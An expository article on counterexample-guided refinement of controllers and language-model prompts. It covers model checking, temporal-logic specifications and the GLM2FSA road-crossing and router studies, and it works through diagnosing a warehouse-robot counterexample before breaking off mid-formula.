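# Counterexample-guided refinement of controllers and prompts

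## What the loop consists of

Counterexample-guided refinement is a method for correcting an automated system by examining how it can fail. The part being corrected is usually a controller, which chooses actions based on what it observes. A designer states in a formal language what the controller must always or never do, and a tool called a verifier searches every possible sequence of events for one in which the controller breaks that requirement. If the verifier finds such a sequence, it returns it as a counterexample. The designer studies the counterexample, changes something and runs the verifier again.

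Engineers have long used this method on circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. Since 2022, researchers have also applied it to controllers that a language model (a text-generating system such as GPT-3) produces from a written prompt. In these cases, they may change the prompt.

### The parts, in one small example

The controller of a lift with one door can be a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. When a call comes in the waiting state, the controller sends a command to close the door. One step later it starts the motor. When the car reaches the right floor, the controller stops the motor, opens the door and returns to the waiting state. Other controllers are ordinary programs, or feedback laws that use a formula to turn sensor readings into commands.

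The environment model formally describes how the world responds to the controller's actions. In this example, the motor always carries out its commands. When the controller orders the door to shut, the door either shuts by the next step or stays open because a bag is in the way. The model assigns no probability to the bag, but the verifier must check that case because the model allows it.

The specification is the formal statement of what every run must satisfy. A common language for it is linear temporal logic, a logic of runs over time, with G for "always" and F for "eventually" (some authors draw a box and a diamond instead). The lift must never move with its door open:

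G ¬(moving ∧ open)

Published lift examples contain similar formulas. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) has one for a building with many floors, requiring that the door at a floor is never open unless the car is standing there. Requirements can also use F. For example, G(call → F arrived) means that after every call, the car eventually arrives. Specifications can include assumptions about the environment too. For its lift example, *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) assumes that nobody can withdraw a request after making it.

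The verifier checks all runs of the controller and the environment model against the specification. To do so it pairs each state of the controller with each state of the environment model and keeps the steps that both permit. The result is the product automaton, which contains every joint run. Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models*, write the whole check in one line:

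M ⊗ C ⊨ Φ

Here M is the environment model, C the controller, M ⊗ C their product automaton and Φ the specification. The line is true when every run of the product satisfies Φ. The verifier in such work is typically a model checker, which checks this by searching all the states, whereas simulation explores only the runs that someone chose to try.

For the lift, the search turns up a violation after two steps:

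| Step | Door | Car | Controller's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | open | standing, call waiting | shut the door |
| 1 | still open, bag in the way | standing | start the motor |
| 2 | open | moving | none |

This table is a complete counterexample. A reader can follow it line by line, and every line is consistent with both the controller's rules and the environment model.

### Two shapes of failure

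The run above is finite, and nothing that happens after step 2 can undo the violation. Requirements that something bad never happens are called safety properties. A verifier can refute one by finding a single path from the start to a violation.

If the designer repairs the controller so that it repeats the order to shut until the door is closed, and only then starts the motor, the safety property holds. But G(call → F arrived) fails, because the environment model allows the bag to stay in the doorway forever. No finite run can prove this failure, because however long the car has stood there, somebody might move the bag at the next step and the car might still arrive. A counterexample to a liveness property, which states that something good eventually happens, must therefore be infinite.

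An infinite run sounds like an awkward thing for a tool to print. It can be printed because the run may end in a cycle. Caltais, Guetlein and Leue (2019), in *Causality for General LTL-definable Properties*, give an example with a lift that serves floors 0, 1 and 2 and that, when two calls are waiting, goes to the lower floor first. Write E for the car being on a floor and B for somebody pressing the button there. The run is

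E0, B2, (B1, E1, B0, E0) repeated for ever

Someone on floor 2 presses the elevator button. People on floors 1 and 0 then keep pressing theirs, so the car shuttles between those floors and the passenger on floor 2 waits forever. Researchers call this kind of sequence a lasso, meaning a finite stem followed by a loop.

Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper proved that if a system with finitely many states violates a formula of linear temporal logic, then some violating run is a lasso. *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification* (2016) builds on this result. Counterexamples in ordinary software verification take the same two shapes. In *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026), the counterexample to a safety property is a finite trace from the program's entry to a call of an error function, and the counterexample to termination is an infinite trace, which a lasso can represent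 if the state space is finite.

A verifier can look for a lasso directly. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, explain how for the simplest liveness property, F P, where P is some plain fact such as "the message has arrived". Fix a length k and write v₀, …, vₖ for the states along a possible run. Let I(v) mean that v is an initial state and R(v, w) that the system can step from v to w. A counterexample of length k exists exactly when some choice of states makes all three of these formulas true:

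path(k) = I(v₀) ∧ R(v₀, v₁) ∧ … ∧ R(vₖ₋₁, vₖ)

cycle(k) = R(vₖ, v₀) ∨ R(vₖ, v₁) ∨ … ∨ R(vₖ, vₖ)

property(k) = ¬P(v₀) ∧ ¬P(v₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬P(vₖ)

The states form a real run, the last one leads back to an earlier one (or to itself), and P is false in every state. A satisfiability solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true, looks for such a run. The technique works on large designs. Clarke and colleagues cite a circuit with 9,510 latches (one-bit memory elements) in which a solver found the shortest bug, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds.

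If no choice of states gives a counterexample of length k or less, then either the property holds or the shortest counterexample is longer than k. A loop that treats this result as proof that the property holds will sometimes accept a faulty controller.

### The order of work

With these parts in hand, the loop is short:

```
controller := propose(prompt)
repeat until the budget runs out:
    result := verify(controller, environment model, specification)
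    if result is a pass:
        return controller, with the environment model
                           and specification it passed against
    if result is no verdict:
        simplify the environment model or raise the limits
        continue
    diagnosis := interpret(result.counterexample)
    target := choose(controller, prompt,
                     specification, environment model)
              in the light of diagnosis
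    revise target
    if target is the prompt:
        controller := propose(prompt)
```

The proposer may be a person, a search procedure or a language model. If the loop uses no language model, it has no prompt. The "no verdict" branch handles cases where the verifier runs out of memory or time. Most of the difficulty is in the "interpret" and "choose" lines, although they look the simplest.

In the lecture slides *Introduction to Model Checking*, Katoen (2013) gives the standard routine after a violation, which is to replay the counterexample in simulation, refine the model, the design or the property, and repeat the entire procedure. When a language model generates the controller, the designer can also refine the prompt.

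For the blocked door, the obvious fix is to make the controller check the door before it starts the motor. If a language model wrote the controller from a prompt that doesn't mention the door, the prompt needs the change as well, because a patch to the automaton lasts only until somebody generates the controller again. But if the real lift has an interlock, a switch that cuts power to the motor while the door is open, the environment model needs correcting instead. The run is then a spurious counterexample, one that the environment model allows but the real system cannot produce.

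Changing the controller in response to a spurious counterexample wastes effort and may make the lift more restrictive than it needs to be. Changing the environment model or the specification in response to a genuine counterexample is worse. If the designer adds a non-existent interlock to the environment model, or restricts the formula to trips on which nothing blocks the door, the original controller passes, but the real lift still sets off with its door open. Merz (2008), in a textbook chapter on model checking, warns that when limited time and memory force the use of an approximate model, a reported error may be an artefact of the approximation, and a pass no longer guarantees a correct system.

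If the bag can stay in the doorway forever, no controller can satisfy both lift requirements, because the car may not move with the door open and cannot arrive without moving. The specification is then unrealizable. A designer who keeps rewriting the controller will at some point drop the door check to get the car moving, which brings back the first violation. A revision that repairs one violation but reintroduces or creates another is called a regression. The loop instead needs an assumption that somebody eventually removes the bag, and a person has to judge whether that is true of the building.

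Similarly, the passenger stranded on floor 2 may show that the "lower floor first" rule is bad and the controller should change, or that the requirement is too strict. *Combining closed-loop test generation and execution by means of model checking* (2019) lists two versions of the requirement for its own lift. The strict version requires that pressing a button eventually brings the car, whatever other buttons people press. The looser version is also satisfied if somebody presses a button on another floor. If that includes later presses, the endless shuttle satisfies the looser version even though the passenger is still waiting. A verifier can't determine which version the building's owners want.

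### What a counterexample gives, and what it leaves out

The run in the table rules out every controller that would give the same orders when faced with the same observations, however else their designs differ, whereas a bare "fail" rules out only the controller that was tested. A score such as 97 safe trips out of 100 lets a designer rank two controllers, but it depends on which trips were tried and doesn't show when either controller went wrong. A counterexample shows that moment, the orders that led up to it and the behaviour of the environment that made them dangerous. EMC, the first model checker built by Clarke and Emerson's group, reported that a property was false without producing a counterexample. Clarke and colleagues report that Michael Browne added counterexamples to its successor in 1984, and that some people now use model checking only to find them.

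A counterexample shows only one failure. Debbi's overview of research on counterexamples describes their main purpose as helping the designer find the source of an error, but the designer still has to find it. Caltais and colleagues point out that a counterexample can be very long, that many of its events may be unrelated to the violation, and that a very large number of other runs may violate the same property. In the lift run, the call and the bag are both necessary for the violation, but a fuller environment model would also include the lights, the floor display and the passengers' weight, and the printout would give all of them the same prominence.

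The run also does not show how to fix the problem. The designer could have the controller read the door sensor, wait longer before starting the motor, or ask for an interlock. Waiting longer prevents this particular run but fails when the bag stays a moment longer. Only another verification can distinguish that bad repair from the good ones.

### Where the idea came from

The loop draws on model checking, which Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France developed independently in the early 1980s, and on learning theory. *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) studies a learner that tries to identify an unknown regular language, a set of strings that some finite automaton accepts. The learner may ask a teacher whether a given string belongs to the set and whether its current hypothesis is correct. If the hypothesis is wrong, the teacher must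 supply a string that the hypothesis classifies incorrectly. Angluin showed that these two kinds of question suffice to learn any regular language exactly. Later theorists isolated the contribution of the counterexample, and Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues analyse Angluin's query types alongside restricted versions in which the teacher returns no counterexample.

Angluin's learner must find one particular language, so its hypothesis can wrongly accept some strings or wrongly reject others. A controller specification usually allows many correct controllers, and a counterexample can then only be something the controller does but should not do.

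Around 2000, model checking gained its own loop, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, in which the verifier works on a simplified version of the system and uses spurious counterexamples to decide where to restore detail. Program synthesis followed later in the decade with counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), in which a search procedure proposes a candidate that handles all the counterexamples so far and a verifier looks for a new one. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, showed that CEGIS and Angluin's algorithm both follow one scheme, a dialogue between a learner and an oracle, and differ mainly in which questions the oracle can answer. A CEGIS oracle may be able to report only that it found no counterexample, as a search up to length k does, which is weaker than certifying that the program is correct.

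All these proposers were algorithms with a defined way of using a counterexample. In 2022, Yang and colleagues used a language model as the proposer instead. Their system, GLM2FSA, turns the model's step-by-step instructions into a finite automaton and verifies it. In one of its two refinement modes, a person reads the counterexample and rewrites the prompt. Their first example is a controller for crossing the road.

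## A complete run: a controller for crossing the road

GLM2FSA had no verifier at first. In *Learning Automata-Based Task Knowledge Representation from Large-Scale Generative Language Models*, Yang, Gaglione and Topcu (2022) asked GPT-3 how to cross a road and converted its answer into a finite automaton. When they asked for more detail, the instructions ended by saying to look both ways again after reaching the other side and, if cars were coming, go back to step 1. The automaton followed the text exactly, so a pedestrian who had already crossed could start crossing again. The researchers found this mistake by reading the automaton themselves, and they named automatic verification as future work.

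A revision in August 2023 added the verifier and the step of rewriting the prompt in response to a counterexample. A conference version with driving tasks followed in 2025. The run described here comes from the 2023 revision, which used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the mistakes themselves matter less than how the loop exposed them and what repairing them required.

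### From written steps to an automaton

GLM2FSA prompts GPT-3 with "Steps for:" and the task, followed by an unfinished "[1]" on the next line. GPT-3 continues the text it receives, so it writes a numbered list. GLM2FSA has rules for a few keywords, such as "if" and "wait", but not for their synonyms, so it also makes GPT-3 more likely to use those keywords.

GPT-3 produced four steps for crossing at a traffic light: locate the light, wait for it to turn green, look both ways, and cross if no cars are coming. A parser picks out each verb and the words that belong to it and reduces them to their basic form, so "cars are coming" becomes "car come". Phrases attached to a word like "if" or "wait" become conditions, which are true or false at any given moment. The other phrases become actions. A negated phrase becomes the negation of the positive condition, so "no cars are coming" becomes ¬(car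 come) and the automaton doesn't treat a statement and its opposite as two unrelated facts.

Each step then becomes a state, and the keywords determine the transitions. A plain step has one transition, which performs the action and leads to the next state. A step with "wait", "after" or "until" stays where it is until its condition holds. A step with "if" has one transition for when the condition holds and another for when it doesn't. A phrase such as "proceed to [4]" jumps to the state for step 4. By these rules the four steps become roughly the following automaton, where ε means that the controller takes no action:

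| State | Condition | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | locate the traffic light | 2 |
| 2 | green | ε | 3 |
| 2 | not green | ε | 2 |
| 3 | always | look both ways | 4 |
| 4 | no car coming | cross the road | done |
| 4 | car coming | ε | 4 |

GPT-3's instruction to cross if no cars are coming leaves open what to do when one is, so the bottom row depends on translation rules that people wrote. In the 2022 text, a controller whose "if" condition failed moved on to the next state without acting. At step 4 that would take it to "done" with the pedestrian still on the kerb. In the 2025 version, Yang and colleagues keep the controller in the same state until the condition holds, and in the 2023 run the pedestrian also waits for the cars. A faulty controller can therefore come from a bad rule as well as from bad instructions.

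In symbols, the controller is a tuple ⟨Σ, A, Q, q₀, δ⟩. Q is its set of states and q₀ is the state it starts in. Σ contains every combination of true and false conditions the controller might observe, and A contains its actions. The function δ encodes the table, with δ(q, σ, a, q′) = 1 if the controller, in state q and observing σ, may take action a and move to q′, and 0 otherwise. The definition allows several choices in the same situation, and the verifier has to examine all of them.

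### Joining the controller to the road

The environment model for the road has six states, p₀ to p₅. Every run starts in p₀, which the pedestrian can leave only by taking the action "approach pedestrian crossing". Before the pedestrian reaches the goal, the model distinguishes moments when the light is green and no car is coming from all other moments. Crossing on red leads to p₅, from which the pedestrian can't reach the goal.

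Before joining the controller and the environment model, GLM2FSA has to make their vocabulary match. If GPT-3 wrote "walk over" where the environment model has "cross road", the verifier would treat these as different actions and report a failure caused by wording, not behaviour. In the 2023 revision, the program gives the language model pairs of phrases and asks whether the two have the same effect. In the 2025 version, it asks the language model to rewrite the steps using the environment model's terms. Both methods save a lot of tedious work, but the language model's matches are not verified, and a wrong match changes which controller the verifier examines.

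Each state of the product automaton is a pair (p, q), with p from the environment model and q from the controller. The automaton starts in (p₀, q₀) and can move from (p, q) to (p′, q′) exactly when there is some action a for which both of these hold:

δ(q, λ(p), a, q′) = 1

δ_M(p, a, p′) = 1

Here λ(p) is the set of conditions that are true in p and that the controller can observe, and δ_M(p, a, p′) = 1 means that action a can take the environment from p to p′. The upper line covers what the controller may do given what it observes, and the lower line covers how the environment may respond.

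The controller in the table has five states, counting "done", so its product with the six states of the road has at most 30. NuSMV, the open-source model checker that GLM2FSA uses, can search that exhaustively. Each step of a run carries a label that lists the conditions true at that moment and the action taken, and NuSMV checks whether every labelled run satisfies the specification:

(traffic light ∧ G F (green ∧ ¬car)) → F goal

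G F means "again and again, without end". The formula requires that if there is a traffic light, and if moments with a green light and no car keep recurring, then the pedestrian eventually reaches the goal. The part before the arrow is an assumption about the environment. Without it, the light could stay red forever, and no controller could get a careful pedestrian across. (At a road with no traffic light the formula holds whatever the controller does, so passing it there would prove nothing.)

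The brackets in the assumption also matter, because G F (green ∧ ¬car) is stronger than G F green together with G F ¬car. At a junction where cars arrive with every green light and disappear with every red one, the light is green infinitely often and the road is clear infinitely often, but never at the same time. The controller that finally passes depends on the stronger assumption to rule out such junctions.

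### A missing action

NuSMV rejected the controller. The counterexample was the environment state p₀ repeated forever, a lasso whose loop has a single state. In the full run of pairs, the controller advances through its first few states while the environment stays in p₀. Yang and colleagues print only the environment state from each pair to keep the traces short.

The user also receives the run as labels, which here amount to "not approaching the crossing" and "goal not reached", over and over. Since the run violates the formula, it must satisfy the assumption that the light keeps turning green with no car in sight. The pedestrian keeps getting chances to cross but never reaches the kerb, because none of GPT-3's four steps is to walk there.

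It is debatable whether GPT-3 made a real mistake here. A person told to locate the traffic light would probably walk over to it, so the instructions and the environment model would describe the same walk at different levels of detail. If the vocabulary check had paired "locate the traffic light" with "approach pedestrian crossing", this counterexample would not have appeared. But a machine that executes the steps literally would stay where it was, so the omission was worth fixing.

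The user wrote a new prompt that asked GPT-3 to refine the steps "with an action 'approach pedestrian crossing'" and then listed the old steps. GPT-3 again returned four steps. It had replaced locating the light with approaching the crossing, although the prompt hadn't asked it to drop anything, and left the other three steps unchanged. The environment model doesn't use the step of locating the light, so losing it did no harm. In another task, the dropped step might have been one that an earlier revision had added, which would be a regression. Because a revised prompt can change any line of the instructions, GLM2FSA rebuilds the automaton from the new text and NuSMV checks the whole automaton again.

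### Crossing on red

The new controller looks right. It approaches the crossing, waits for green, looks both ways and crosses if no cars are coming. NuSMV rejected it as well, with the run p₀, p₁, p₃ and then p₅ forever. Yang and colleagues explain that the light can change back to red while the pedestrian is waiting for the cars. Spelled out, such a run might go like this:

| Moment | Light | Cars | What the controller does |
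|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | coming | approaches the crossing |
| 2 | green | coming | stops waiting for the light |
| 3 | green | coming | looks both ways |
| 4 | red | coming | waits for the cars |
| 5 | red | none | crosses |

Both conditions are true when the controller tests them, but it tests the light at step 2 and the cars at step 4, without checking the light again in between. Being in state 4 means only that the light was green earlier, but the controller acts as if the light is still green.

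Yang and colleagues remark that a person could easily miss this case. That seems right, probably because people fill the gap without noticing. Anyone who follows such instructions on a real street keeps watching the light, but an automaton checks only the conditions on its current transitions.

For the second revision, the user asked GPT-3 to make sure that the pedestrian crosses only when the light is green and no cars are coming. GPT-3 kept the first three steps and extended the fourth so that the pedestrian crosses if both conditions hold. In the automaton, the condition for crossing becomes green ∧ ¬car, and otherwise the controller waits in state 4. The controller passed the third check.

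The controller is small enough to check this result by hand. The approach takes the pedestrian out of p₀. The assumption guarantees that the light eventually turns green, so the wait at step 2 ends, and looking both ways leads directly to step 4. There the controller waits for a moment with a green light and no car. The assumption guarantees that such moments keep recurring, so one will come after the controller reaches step 4, and crossing then leads to the goal. With the weaker assumption, the argument fails at the last step, because the controller could wait forever at a junction where a car is present whenever the light is green.

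### Where the rule against red lights sits

The specification requires only that the pedestrian eventually gets across, and does not forbid crossing on red. NuSMV detected the fault because the environment model sends a pedestrian who crosses on red to p₅, from which the pedestrian cannot reach the goal. The counterexample therefore shows the violation as a failure to get across.

As a description of the world this is false. Most people who cross an empty road on red reach the other side. In this environment model p₅ works as a penalty, and the prohibition is built into the way the road responds. The rule could instead have gone into the specification:

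G (cross → (green ∧ ¬car))

With this clause, NuSMV could have returned a finite counterexample that ends at the moment of crossing, and anyone who read the specification would have known that crossing on red was forbidden. The version with p₅ covers the whole task with a single short formula, but an edit to the environment model can remove the rule against crossing on red without any change to the specification. If an engineer noticed that p₅ is unrealistic and let the pedestrian walk on to the far side, the controller that crosses on red would pass.

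The study's own appendix gives an example of this. It prints NuSMV code for a simpler environment model with three states: a start, a goal and a trap. Crossing leads to the trap if a car is coming and to the goal if not, whatever the colour of the light. The light matters only because of an assumption that no car comes while it is green. In this model, the pedestrian who sets off at moment 5 in the table above arrives safely.

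The code contains other choices of the same kind. Crossing takes a single step, so the light cannot change while the pedestrian is halfway over. The code also includes an assumption that a road stays clear for a short time after somebody has looked and found it clear, but this assumption is switched off. The controller reaching its "done" state and the pedestrian reaching the goal are separate conditions, and the code requires both to be true at the same moment. Otherwise, a controller could stop at "done" while the pedestrian was somewhere else.

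The 2025 version has a fault much like the one at the traffic light, but in this version an explicit rule exposes it. GPT-4 wrote instructions for turning right at a stop sign: approach, stop, observe the traffic, wait for any pedestrian, wait for any car, then turn. A pedestrian can step out while the controller waits for a car, and the controller turns anyway because it has already checked for pedestrians. The user's revision merged the two checks into one, so the controller goes back to observing the traffic if it sees either a pedestrian or a car.

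This controller broke a safety property that Yang and colleagues explain as never turning or going straight while pedestrians are in view. The formula printed beside that explanation joins the two parts with "and" instead of "if", so it requires a pedestrian to be in view at every moment, which no controller can ensure. This is presumably a misprint, since many controllers in the study satisfied the rule. But a verifier given the printed formula would have rejected them all, and each counterexample would have led the user to look for a fault in the wrong place.

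### Restarting a router

The other example of manual refinement in the 2023 revision concerns an internet connection that has stopped working. GPT-3 gave seven steps for restarting a modem and a router, including unplugging both devices, reconnecting the modem, reconnecting the router and watching the indicator lights. Yang and colleagues built the environment model from the restart instructions of Spectrum, an American internet provider, and the specification was F goal. The two texts used different words for the same actions, so the program prompted GPT-3 to compare four pairs of phrases, such as disconnecting the router's power source and turning off the router. GPT-3 classified all four pairs as equivalent.

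The verifier then found two missing waits. The first counterexample was p₀, p₁, p₂ and then p₅ forever, because the controller did not pause as Spectrum's instructions require. The user asked GPT-3 to include "wait two minutes" after plugging in the modem, and it did. The next counterexample went through p₀, p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ and ended in p₅, because the pause after turning on the router was missing. The user asked for that pause too, and the controller passed.

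The longer trace reflects progress, since the repaired controller got two states further before it failed. It also shows a drawback of receiving one counterexample at a time. Both faults were the same omission, and the later one was present from the start, but the verifier could not show it in any run that had already ended in p₅. A user who had looked up the modem pause in Spectrum's instructions would probably have seen the router pause too, and could have asked for both in one prompt.

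The language model also seems unnecessary in this example. The environment model already contains every required action in the right order, and F goal is the entire task, so a search for a path from p₀ to the goal should have produced the correct instructions directly. In the 2025 version, Yang and colleagues explain that they cannot compute a controller from the environment model in this way because the specification may cover only critical safety requirements and leave out the rest of the task. That is a good reason for driving, because a car could obey all five of their traffic rules and never make the left turn it was supposed to make. The knowledge of how to turn left has to come from somewhere else. The reason doesn't apply to the router, so the example is better read as a test of whether GPT-3's instructions agree with an independent source.

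### The person in the loop

The road and router tasks had four revised prompts between them. Each revision removed the fault that the verifier had reported, and none caused a regression. These results show that the procedure can work from start to finish, converting text into an automaton in which a model checker finds faults that are hard to see in the text. They don't establish how often it works, because the researchers picked the tasks and each task has only one run.

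The prompts also reveal who did the repairing. For the road, the user told GPT-3 which action was missing and later which two conditions to combine. For the router, the user named the missing wait, its length and its place in the list. GPT-3 never received a counterexample in any of the four revisions. It received a finished diagnosis along with a request to work it into a short list of steps, and the same user could have typed the change into the list directly. So the study provides evidence that GPT-3 could follow specific editing instructions, and that its counterexamples were clear enough for a researcher to act on. It provides none that GPT-3 could learn anything from a counterexample. (GLM2FSA also has an automatic mode, which asks for more detailed substeps instead of having a person revise the prompt.)

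The 2025 version adds a quantitative test, in which Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 write instructions for eight driving tasks: turning left, turning right, going straight and making a U-turn, each at a traffic light and at a stop sign. They used 25 random seeds for each task and checked the resulting 200 controllers against five traffic rules. After at most two rounds of refinement, the controllers satisfied the rules with a probability of over 90 percent. The abstract reports a 40 percent improvement but doesn't make clear whether this means percentage points or a relative gain.

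This comparison covers the same controllers before and after refinement, with no group in which GPT-4 tried again from the original prompt. Such a group could have done rather well. Suppose that half of all controllers pass at the first attempt, and that GPT-4 gets up to two fresh attempts at each one that fails. If the attempts are independent, 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent, will pass without anyone reading a counterexample. If 65 percent pass at the first attempt, the figure rises to about 96 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because a language model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same task, so plain repetition would probably do worse. Without a comparison group to measure how much worse, we don't know how much the counterexamples themselves helped.

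Even in the 2025 version, a person reads each counterexample and edits the prompt. With 200 controllers and up to two rounds each, that could mean reading several hundred counterexamples. Two of the researchers, Yang and Topcu, have also worked on a method that avoids this labour. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, by Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, describes human feedback as labour-intensive and costly, and uses automated feedback from formal methods to train the language model itself.

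## Reading a counterexample and deciding what is at fault

A counterexample shows that the controller violates the specification when run in the environment model, but not which of the three is wrong. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 41 engineers at Bosch for *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*. One verification expert there described the key question as "whether the model or the specification is wrong". If a language model wrote the controller, the fault may also lie in the prompt or in the translation of the written instructions into an automaton.

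### One run with five explanations

Suppose a warehouse robot carries a tote (a plastic crate) from a shelf to a packing bench. On the way it goes through a crossing that people also use. A barrier keeps people from entering the crossing while it is down, and the robot can raise and lower it by radio. Anyone already inside when the barrier comes down soon walks out. The specification requires that the robot eventually delivers the tote, and that it never shares the crossing with a person:

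G ¬(robot in crossing ∧ person in crossing)

The verifier rejects the controller and returns this run:

| Step | Robot | Person | Barrier | Battery | Controller's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at the shelf, empty | in the aisle | up | 81% | lift the tote |
| 1 | at the shelf, loaded | in the aisle | up | 80% | drive to the stop line |
| 2 | at the stop line | in the aisle | up | 80% | enter the crossing |
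| 3 | in the crossing | in the crossing | up | 79% | drive on |

The crossing was empty when the controller gave the order to enter, and a person walked in at the same moment. Most readers would conclude that the controller should have lowered the barrier. Whether that is the right repair depends on facts that the run doesn't contain:

| Fault | Symptom | Test | What to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
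| Controller | The prompt explains the barrier, but these instructions never use it | Generate more controllers from the same prompt; most of them lower the barrier | The controller |
| Prompt | The prompt doesn't mention a barrier | Generate more controllers; none of them lowers it | The prompt, then generate again |
| Translation | The instructions include "lower the barrier", but the automaton has no such action | Compare the instructions with the automaton's transition at step 2 | The translation rule or the list of matching phrases |
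| Environment model | In the real warehouse, the barrier drops automatically when a robot reaches the stop line | Replay the run; the person can't get in | The environment model |
| Specification | The run can happen, but the staff see nothing wrong, because the person is an attendant who walks with the robot | Show the run and some variants of it to the people responsible for the rule | The specification, if they agree |

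### Working through the run

A replay shows whether the run can happen. The engineer repeats it on the real robot, with a dummy in place of the person, or in a simulator with more detail than the environment model. The engineer has to force the environment's moves as well as the controller's, so somebody pushes the dummy towards the crossing just as the robot enters. If the barrier drops by itself and stops the dummy, the counterexample is spurious. If the robot does something the table doesn't show, such as braking at the stop line, the software on the robot differs from the controller the verifier examined, and the engineer has to resolve that difference first.

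A failed replay shows that a counterexample is spurious only if the reason for the failure is known. Ten attempts in which the dummy arrives too late show only that the timing is difficult, but finding the switch that drops the barrier explains why the counterexample cannot happen. A successful replay in a simulator is weaker evidence than one on the warehouse floor, because the simulator may also leave out that switch.

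If the run can happen, the engineer looks for the first step at which a different order would have avoided the violation and still allowed the delivery. Without the delivery condition, that would be step 0, since a robot that never lifts the tote never meets anybody. The new order must also prevent the violation in other runs. Waiting one step at the stop line would have let the robot see the person and stay out, but with the barrier up, somebody else could walk in at any later moment.

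Both conditions fit into one definition. Let W be the set of states from which some controller can satisfy the whole specification, whatever the environment does. If the specification is realizable, the run starts in W. It ends outside W, because the violation has already happened. So there is a first step i at which the run leaves:

sᵢ ∈ W and sᵢ₊₁ ∉ W

At that step (here i = 2), another order would have kept the run inside W. The robot could have lowered the barrier, waited for the crossing to empty and then driven through. The orders at steps 0 and 1 did no harm, because the robot could still have done all of this after them.

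Some runs have no such step. If the environment model left out the barrier, the run would start outside W, and no revision of the controller could help. The replay would not reveal this omission, because it tests only what the run contains. A run that violates a liveness requirement can also stay inside W forever. For example, a robot that waits forever at the stop line could lower the barrier at any time. No single wait is the mistake, so the engineer has to examine the whole loop.

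An engineer who knows the step can check the translation more easily by comparing one instruction with one transition. *ModelWisdom* (2026) describes a tool that supports this comparison for TLA+, a language for specifying systems. The user clicks on a transition in the graph and sees the code that produced it.

The engineer checks the environment model next, even if the replay succeeded. This means comparing the actions the model allows at step 2 with what the equipment in the building can do, including whether the robot can lower the barrier from the stop line and whether the barrier comes down within one step. If the barrier takes three steps, a controller that enters the crossing one step after giving the order will pass the check, but in the building it will enter before the barrier is down, when someone may still be crossing.

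The specification should be checked last, because weakening it can make any counterexample disappear. The people responsible for the rule should see the run before anyone shows them a proposed change. They should also see variants, such as the robot standing still in the crossing while somebody walks past. The formula is too strict if it rejects a run they accept, and too weak if it accepts a run they object to. The verifier cannot reveal that a formula is too weak, because it reports only violations of the formula it is given.

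A formula can easily be too weak. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning assistant that translates a user's rules into temporal logic. Its template for a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 p.m. is G (Wednesday ∧ 6:00PM) → F dinnerParty. Even if G is read as applying to the whole implication, the formula requires only that the party happen at or after that time, so a plan with dinner on Friday passes.

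### Why the printed run can mislead

As in the lift example, the printed run is only one of many possible violations, and some of its details are irrelevant. If it shows a battery at 9 percent, an engineer might suspect a low-power mode. The engineer can check by fixing the battery at 100 percent and running the verifier again. If the violation remains, the low battery didn't cause it.

*CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) automates some of this cleaning. It uses a language model to help a verifier prove properties of processor designs. It runs several searches in parallel and passes on the shortest counterexamples they find. It then works backwards through the run, using a solver to find which values in each state were enough to produce the next one, and drops the rest. In the warehouse run, this would remove the battery. The tote would stay if the controller checks for a load before driving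 off.

A verifier may also print something that looks like a counterexample but shows no failure. One way to prove that a property P always holds is induction. The verifier checks that P holds in every initial state and that no step leads from a state where P holds to one where it doesn't. If the second check fails, the verifier returns a counterexample to induction, a state s for which some input y and next state s′ satisfy

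P(s) ∧ T(s, y, s′) ∧ ¬P(s′)

T(s, y, s′) means that the system can move from s to s′ on input y. The formula does not require s to be reachable.

Suppose the engineer has repaired the robot so that it always lowers the barrier before it enters the crossing. The verifier might still return a state in which the robot is in the crossing, the barrier is up and a person is about to walk in. The rule holds in that state and fails one step later, but the repaired robot never reaches that state, so changing the controller again would be a mistake. The proof also needs the fact that the barrier is down whenever the robot is in the crossing, and the verifier has to prove that fact too.

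Su and colleagues illustrate the same point with a small circuit that adds three numbers in two different orders. It stores r1 = a + b, r2 = c, r3 = a + c and r4 = b, and one step later it computes d1 = r1 + r2 and d2 = r3 + r4. The property to prove is d1 = d2, which is true because both pairs always add up to a + b + c. A state with r1 = 5, r2 = 1, r3 = 2 and r4 = 2 would lead to d1 = 6 and d2 = 4, but no inputs can produce that state. Once the verifier is given the fact that r1 + r2 = r3 + r4, it can prove the property.

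When the language model proposes a helper fact, CIll first searches for a violation starting from the initial states. If it finds one, the fact is false and the language model has to revise it. If it finds none within its limits, it attempts the induction. If that fails, the proof needs a stronger fact or an additional one. The language model may not edit the design or the original property, or add assumptions, and any run in which it does so counts as a failure.

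Su and colleagues tested CIll on 222 checks for three processors. Existing verifiers proved 146 of them within five hours each. CIll, using ChatGPT-5.2, proved 43 of the other 76, one of them after its time limit. It proved none of the 33 checks left for a processor called serv, whose shortest counterexamples can be close to 100 cycles long. The language model could read the original source code, but the existing verifiers worked from a compiled version, so the comparison doesn't show how much the counterexamples contributed.

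An engineer who receives a run should therefore check that it begins in an initial state before spending time on a replay.

### Finding causes in a trace

In 2012, Beer, Ben-David and colleagues proposed explaining counterexamples with a formal definition of causality. Chockler, who helped develop this analysis, reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) that it became part of RuleBase, IBM's hardware verification platform.

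The idea builds on counterfactual dependence. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009) gives the basic definition, in which the event X = x⁰ is a cause of the outcome φ if

X = x⁰ ∧ φ

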